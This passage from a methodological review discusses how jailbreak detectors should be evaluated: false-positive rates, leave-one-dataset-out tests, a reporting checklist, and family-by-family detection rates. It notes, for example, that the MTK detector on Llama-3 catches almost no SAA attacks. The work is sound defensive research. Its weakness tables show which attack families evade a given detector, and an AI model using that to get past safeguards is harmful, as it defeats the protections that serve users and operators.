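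AUROC can also rank attacks in the wrong order. Carlini and colleagues imagine an attack that identifies 0.1% of the training records with certainty and guesses at random on the rest. Its AUROC is barely above 0.5, lower than the simple attack's, even though it exposes some people's data.

They therefore recommend publishing the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes, optionally with the detection rate at a fixed low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. False-positive rates below 1% take up only a hundredth of the width of a linear axis, but half the width of a logarithmic axis that runs from 0.01% to 100%. The idea has gained support in research on membership inference. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes a "growing consensus" for measuring detection at low false-positive rates, and *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) includes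 curves on logarithmic axes.

The argument only partly applies to jailbreak detectors. A privacy attack succeeds if it exposes a few people with certainty, but a detector that catches 0.1% of jailbreaks with certainty is nearly useless. Detectors need low false-positive rates for a different reason: most prompts are harmless. They also need a high detection rate at the same threshold.

Small test sets limit what such a curve can show. With n harmless prompts, the lowest measurable false-positive rate above zero is 1/n. JailbreakBench has 100 harmless prompts, so it can't measure a rate between 0 and 1%. Measuring a rate of 0.001% would take at least 100,000 harmless prompts.

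### Ten pitfalls in security research

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) lists ten mistakes that can make a security system look better than it is, including unrepresentative data, wrong labels, models that learn shortcuts, thresholds tuned on test data and missing baselines. The researchers checked 30 papers from four leading security conferences, on topics such as malware and network intrusion. Every paper had at least three of the mistakes, at least in part. Unrepresentative data affected 90% of the papers, and 73% used information in development that a deployed system wouldn't have. The papers discussed only 22% of their mistakes.

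An experiment on Android malware shows how much one of these mistakes can matter. Arp and colleagues trained a classifier with harmless apps from Google Play and malicious apps from Chinese app stores. When they used malicious apps from Google Play instead, the detection rate fell from 96.4% to 84.6%. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because the data had ten harmless apps for each malicious one. One of the five most useful features for recognising harmless apps was the web address play.google.com, so the classifier had partly learned where an app came from. Jailbreak detectors can learn the same kind of shortcut from their datasets.

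Several of their recommendations apply directly to jailbreak detectors:

- Define the target before testing, and check a random sample of the labels.
- Set the test data aside early, and don't use it to choose settings or thresholds.
- Include simple models in the comparison, as well as methods that don't use machine learning.
- Discuss false positives in relation to how common harmless cases are.
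- State what the attacker knows, and test attackers who target the system specifically.

Arp and colleagues favour precision and recall when attacks are rare, but Carlini and colleagues prefer detection and false-positive rates because these don't depend on the base rate of attacks, which is often unknown.

Arp and colleagues note that precision can mislead when a test set contains too large a share of attacks, and in that case they recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). MCC is the correlation between a detector's flags and the labels, and it also depends on the share of attacks. A detector that catches 80% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless prompts has an MCC of 0.80 on a balanced test set, but 0.24 when one prompt in a thousand is an attack. Reporting the detection rate, the false-positive rate and an assumed base rate is safer, because readers can then calculate precision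 for their own service.

The 2026 guide *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* still recommends reading the list before designing an experiment.

### Proposals for prompt detectors

Tehabsim and colleagues recommend that researchers testing jailbreak detectors report where the calibration prompts came from, the realised false-positive rate on traffic similar to what the detector handles in use, and the detection rate for each attack family. If a detector uses a reference set, they also recommend testing it with several sets and checking the prompts in them for errors. They would use a nominal false-positive rate of 1% to judge whether a detector is ready for use and keep 5% for comparison with earlier papers. They would still report AUROC as an additional measure of ranking.

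Fomin proposes reporting leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) results alongside cross-validation results, and released code for running both tests. Fomin warns that a small difference between the two results doesn't guarantee safety in use, because neither test includes attackers who adapt.

The two proposals address different problems. A detector could do well under LODO and still flag too many real users' prompts, or have a well-chosen threshold and still fail on a new source of attacks.

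### Gate AI's evaluation

Goehausen and Sousa describe a more complete testing procedure and apply it to their own product, a detector called Gate. The main steps are:

1. Score all the prompts by five-fold cross-validation with a random split.
2. Choose the single threshold that gives the highest F1 possible with a false-positive rate of at most 1%.
3. Repeat the test with near-copies grouped together. The difference in F1 between this grouped split and the random one measures how much near-copies raised the original score.
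4. Run LODO and other checks, and calculate 95% confidence intervals for the main results.

The table compares the chosen threshold with the one that gives the best F1 when there is no limit on false positives.

| Threshold | F1 | Precision | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best F1 with at most 1% false positives | 97.4% | 99.6% | 95.4% | 1.0% |
| Best F1 with no limit | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.9% | 4.2% |

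Removing the limit improves F1 slightly but quadruples the false-positive rate, which is a good argument for setting the limit first.

The 1.0% false-positive rate is an average over all the harmless prompts. On NotInject, a set of harmless prompts for finding overcautious detectors, Gate's rate was 2.7%. The 99.6% precision depends on the share of attacks in the test, which was about 73%, going by the paper's figures. Precision would be far lower on traffic where attacks are rare.

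#### Gaps in the evaluation

Goehausen and Sousa don't state in the text how much F1 differed between the random and grouped splits, although they included the grouped split to measure leakage. Their main results come from the random split. They show the LODO results in a chart and say that one dataset, ilion-bench, scored well below the average because of its role-play format.

One of the other checks can't detect the problem it is meant to find. Goehausen and Sousa compared Gate's existing predictions with shuffled labels. The match was close to chance, which they take as evidence that Gate hadn't benefited from seeing test prompts in training. But any fixed predictions would match shuffled labels at about the chance rate, even those of a detector that had memorised the whole test set. Retraining the detector on shuffled labels would be a better check, which Goehausen and Sousa mention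 but don't include in their routine tests.

Goehausen and Sousa treat other developers' tests of their own products as upper bounds on performance. The same caution should apply to their results for Gate. They also say that customers receive a version trained on additional private data, so its performance may differ.

The paper still sets a useful example. It includes unfavourable results, such as seventh place out of 16 on the BIPIA dataset, and lists conditions the tests didn't cover, including attackers who adapt, very long documents and specialised language such as clinical notes.

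Goehausen and Sousa found that false-positive rates were the rarest metric in other detectors' published results. Even published rates can be hard to interpret. Lakera, a competitor, advertises a rate as low as 0.1% to 0.2%, measured on its own benchmark with calibration for each customer. A published test of its detector on NotInject implies a rate of 12.4%. Both figures could be correct, because the harmless prompts and probably the thresholds differed.

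### A checklist

The table combines these proposals. "Inference" marks items that don't come from the five papers but follow from problems described in earlier sections.

| Item | What to report | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What counts as an attack, and the results of checking a sample of labels | Arp and colleagues |
| Difficult labels | How the test treats failed jailbreaks and harmless requests in jailbreak wording | Inference |
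| Data | The source of every prompt, and any near-copies in the training data | Arp and colleagues; Goehausen and Sousa |
| Split | LODO results beside cross-validation | Fomin |
| Calibration | The harmless prompts used and the nominal false-positive rate | Tehabsim and colleagues |
| Threshold | One threshold for all test sets | Goehausen and Sousa |
| False positives | The realised rate on prompts like those in use | Tehabsim and colleagues |
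| Counts | The number of prompts behind each rate | Inference |
| Detection | The rate for each attack family at a stated false-positive rate | Tehabsim and colleagues |
| ROC curve | The whole curve on logarithmic axes | Carlini and colleagues |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence intervals | Goehausen and Sousa |
| Baselines | Simple alternatives | Arp and colleagues |
| Refusals | How many of the same attacks the protected model refuses by itself | Inference |
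| Seeds | Results for several reference sets | Tehabsim and colleagues |
| Base rate | False positives in relation to a realistic share of attacks | Arp and colleagues |
| Untested conditions | Known gaps, including attackers who adapt | Arp and colleagues; Goehausen and Sousa |

### The checklist for MTK on Llama-3

MTK has a mean AUROC of 0.962 over 12 attack families on Llama-3, its highest on any of the four models Tehabsim and colleagues tested. The next table fills in the checklist from their paper. A dash means the paper gives no result, though other researchers may be able to calculate one from the published code and data. The confidence intervals are Wilson intervals calculated from the reported rates.

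| Item | MTK on Llama-3 |
|---|---|
| Target | Prompts from 12 published attack families, whether or not the attack works |
| Check of a sample of prompt labels | – |
| Harmless test prompts | 500 from ToxicChat, none of them in the calibration set |
| Attack requests that are also in the reference set | – |
| LODO | – |
| Calibration set | About 1,000 ToxicChat prompts |
| Realised false positives, nominal 5% | 16 of 500, or 3.2% (2.0% to 5.1%) |
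| Realised false positives, nominal 1% | 3 of 500, or 0.6% (0.2% to 1.7%) |
| Average detection, nominal 5% | 74.2% |
| Average detection, nominal 1% | 17.4% |
| Detection by family, nominal 1% | 0% for SAA; – for the other 11 |
| Best baseline, nominal 5% | Linear probe, 68.3% |
| Best baseline, nominal 1% | Linear probe, 41.6% |
| The model's own refusals | – |
| Seed | 143, which gave the highest average AUROC of the seeds tried |
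| Range over seeds for each of the 12 families | – |
| Assumed base rate | – |
| Untested conditions | Attackers who adapt; new kinds of attack |

Whether MTK or the linear probe is better depends on the threshold. MTK has the higher AUROC (0.962 against 0.938) and catches slightly more attacks at a nominal false-positive rate of 5%. At 1%, the probe catches more than twice as many as MTK. A developer who chose between them by AUROC would pick the worse detector for a service that can't tolerate many false positives.

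If one prompt in a thousand were an attack and all 12 families were equally common, MTK at the nominal 1% threshold would flag about 34 harmless prompts for every attack it caught, and the probe would flag about 10. These ratios are rough because they rest on only three false positives for MTK and two for the probe.

The dash for repeated requests also matters, because some test attacks may contain a request that is already in MTK's reference set. That set includes 100 plain requests from AdvBench. Zhang and colleagues say they avoided leakage by taking reference and test prompts from different datasets, but they also describe generating attacks from AdvBench. About 100 of the 850 SAA attacks in the replacement set should repeat a reference request, because the replacement set uses all 520 AdvBench requests. Such overlap could make MTK look better than it would on new requests, but it doesn't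 explain why MTK missed nearly all of the SAA attacks.

#### Detection by family

The next table gives detection rates for all 12 families at the nominal 5% false-positive rate. IJP is a collection of jailbreaks that people shared online, JailJudge is a set from another benchmark, and the three PAP families are persuasive rewrites by different language models.

| Attack family | Caught | Detection rate | 95% interval | AUROC |
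|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 478 of 500 | 95.6% | 93% to 97% | 0.984 |
| GCG | 476 of 500 | 95.2% | 93% to 97% | 0.991 |
| IJP | 75 of 80 | 93.8% | 86% to 97% | 0.982 |
| TAP | 46 of 50 | 92.0% | 81% to 97% | 0.975 |
| JailJudge | 438 of 500 | 87.6% | 84% to 90% | 0.976 |
| DrAttack | 431 of 500 | 86.2% | 83% to 89% | 0.960 |
| PAIR | 414 of 500 | 82.8% | 79% to 86% | 0.956 |
| Zulu | 376 of 500 | 75.2% | 71% to 79% | 0.975 |
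| PAP, written by GPT-4 | 32 of 44 | 72.7% | 58% to 84% | 0.958 |
| PAP, written by GPT-3.5 | 13 of 19 | 68.4% | 46% to 85% | 0.953 |
| PAP, written by Llama-2 | 15 of 37 | 40.5% | 26% to 57% | 0.922 |
| SAA | 1 of 500 | 0.2% | 0.04% to 1.1% | 0.918 |

MTK has almost the same AUROC on Llama-2's persuasive rewrites as on the SAA attacks, but it detects about 40% of the rewrites and almost none of the SAA attacks.

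### Objections to detailed reporting

Most of the checklist takes little work. Researchers who have scored their test prompts to calculate AUROC can use the same scores to calculate detection rates for each family. Reporting the calibration set and the seed takes one sentence.

LODO takes more compute because it requires training a new detector for each dataset. Fomin says training each logistic-regression probe took minutes, but LODO could be impractical for detectors that need extensive fine-tuning. If fine-tuning a guard model took 20 hours, a test with 17 datasets would take 340 hours. A less demanding option is to leave out three or four very different datasets, chosen before seeing any results. This wouldn't replace a full LODO test, but it would show whether the detector fails on some unfamiliar sources.

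Some attack families have too few prompts for a precise estimate. The three PAP families have only 100 prompts between them. Combining them would give a detection rate of 60%, with an interval of 50% to 69%, but would hide the gap between GPT-4's rewrites (73%) and Llama-2's (41%), which is probably too large to be chance. It is better to report each family separately with its count and interval, and to test more prompts if an important decision depends on the result.

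Reporting many families also raises the chance that at least one result is misleading. If 12 independent intervals each have a 95% chance of containing the true rate, the chance that at least one doesn't is 46%. A surprisingly low rate in a small family therefore needs another test. The SAA result doesn't have this problem, since MTK missed 499 of 500 attacks.

A more serious concern is that detailed reports could help attackers. Fomin considers this risk for LODO results and concludes that defenders benefit more, because attackers already find ways past detectors by trial and error. That argument is weaker for detection rates by attack family, because an attacker who read that MTK on Llama-3 catches one SAA prompt in 500 would know to try SAA first.

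How much this helps an attacker depends on what they can already find out. MTK's code is public, so an attacker could run the same test. For a private detector, a published table could save the attacker many failed attempts that might have alerted the developer. But a developer can't rely on attackers' ignorance for long. Arp and colleagues recommend testing against attackers who know how the system works. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if its design is public.

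Developers can also publish results without publishing everything an attacker would need. Fomin released the code for training and testing but not the trained probes. For a private detector, a developer could publish the error rates and general types of attack, and give the exact prompts and threshold only to an independent evaluator. The developer could also delay the details of a serious weakness until there is a fix. But if the delay has no end date, customers may keep relying on a detector that misses a whole family of attacks.
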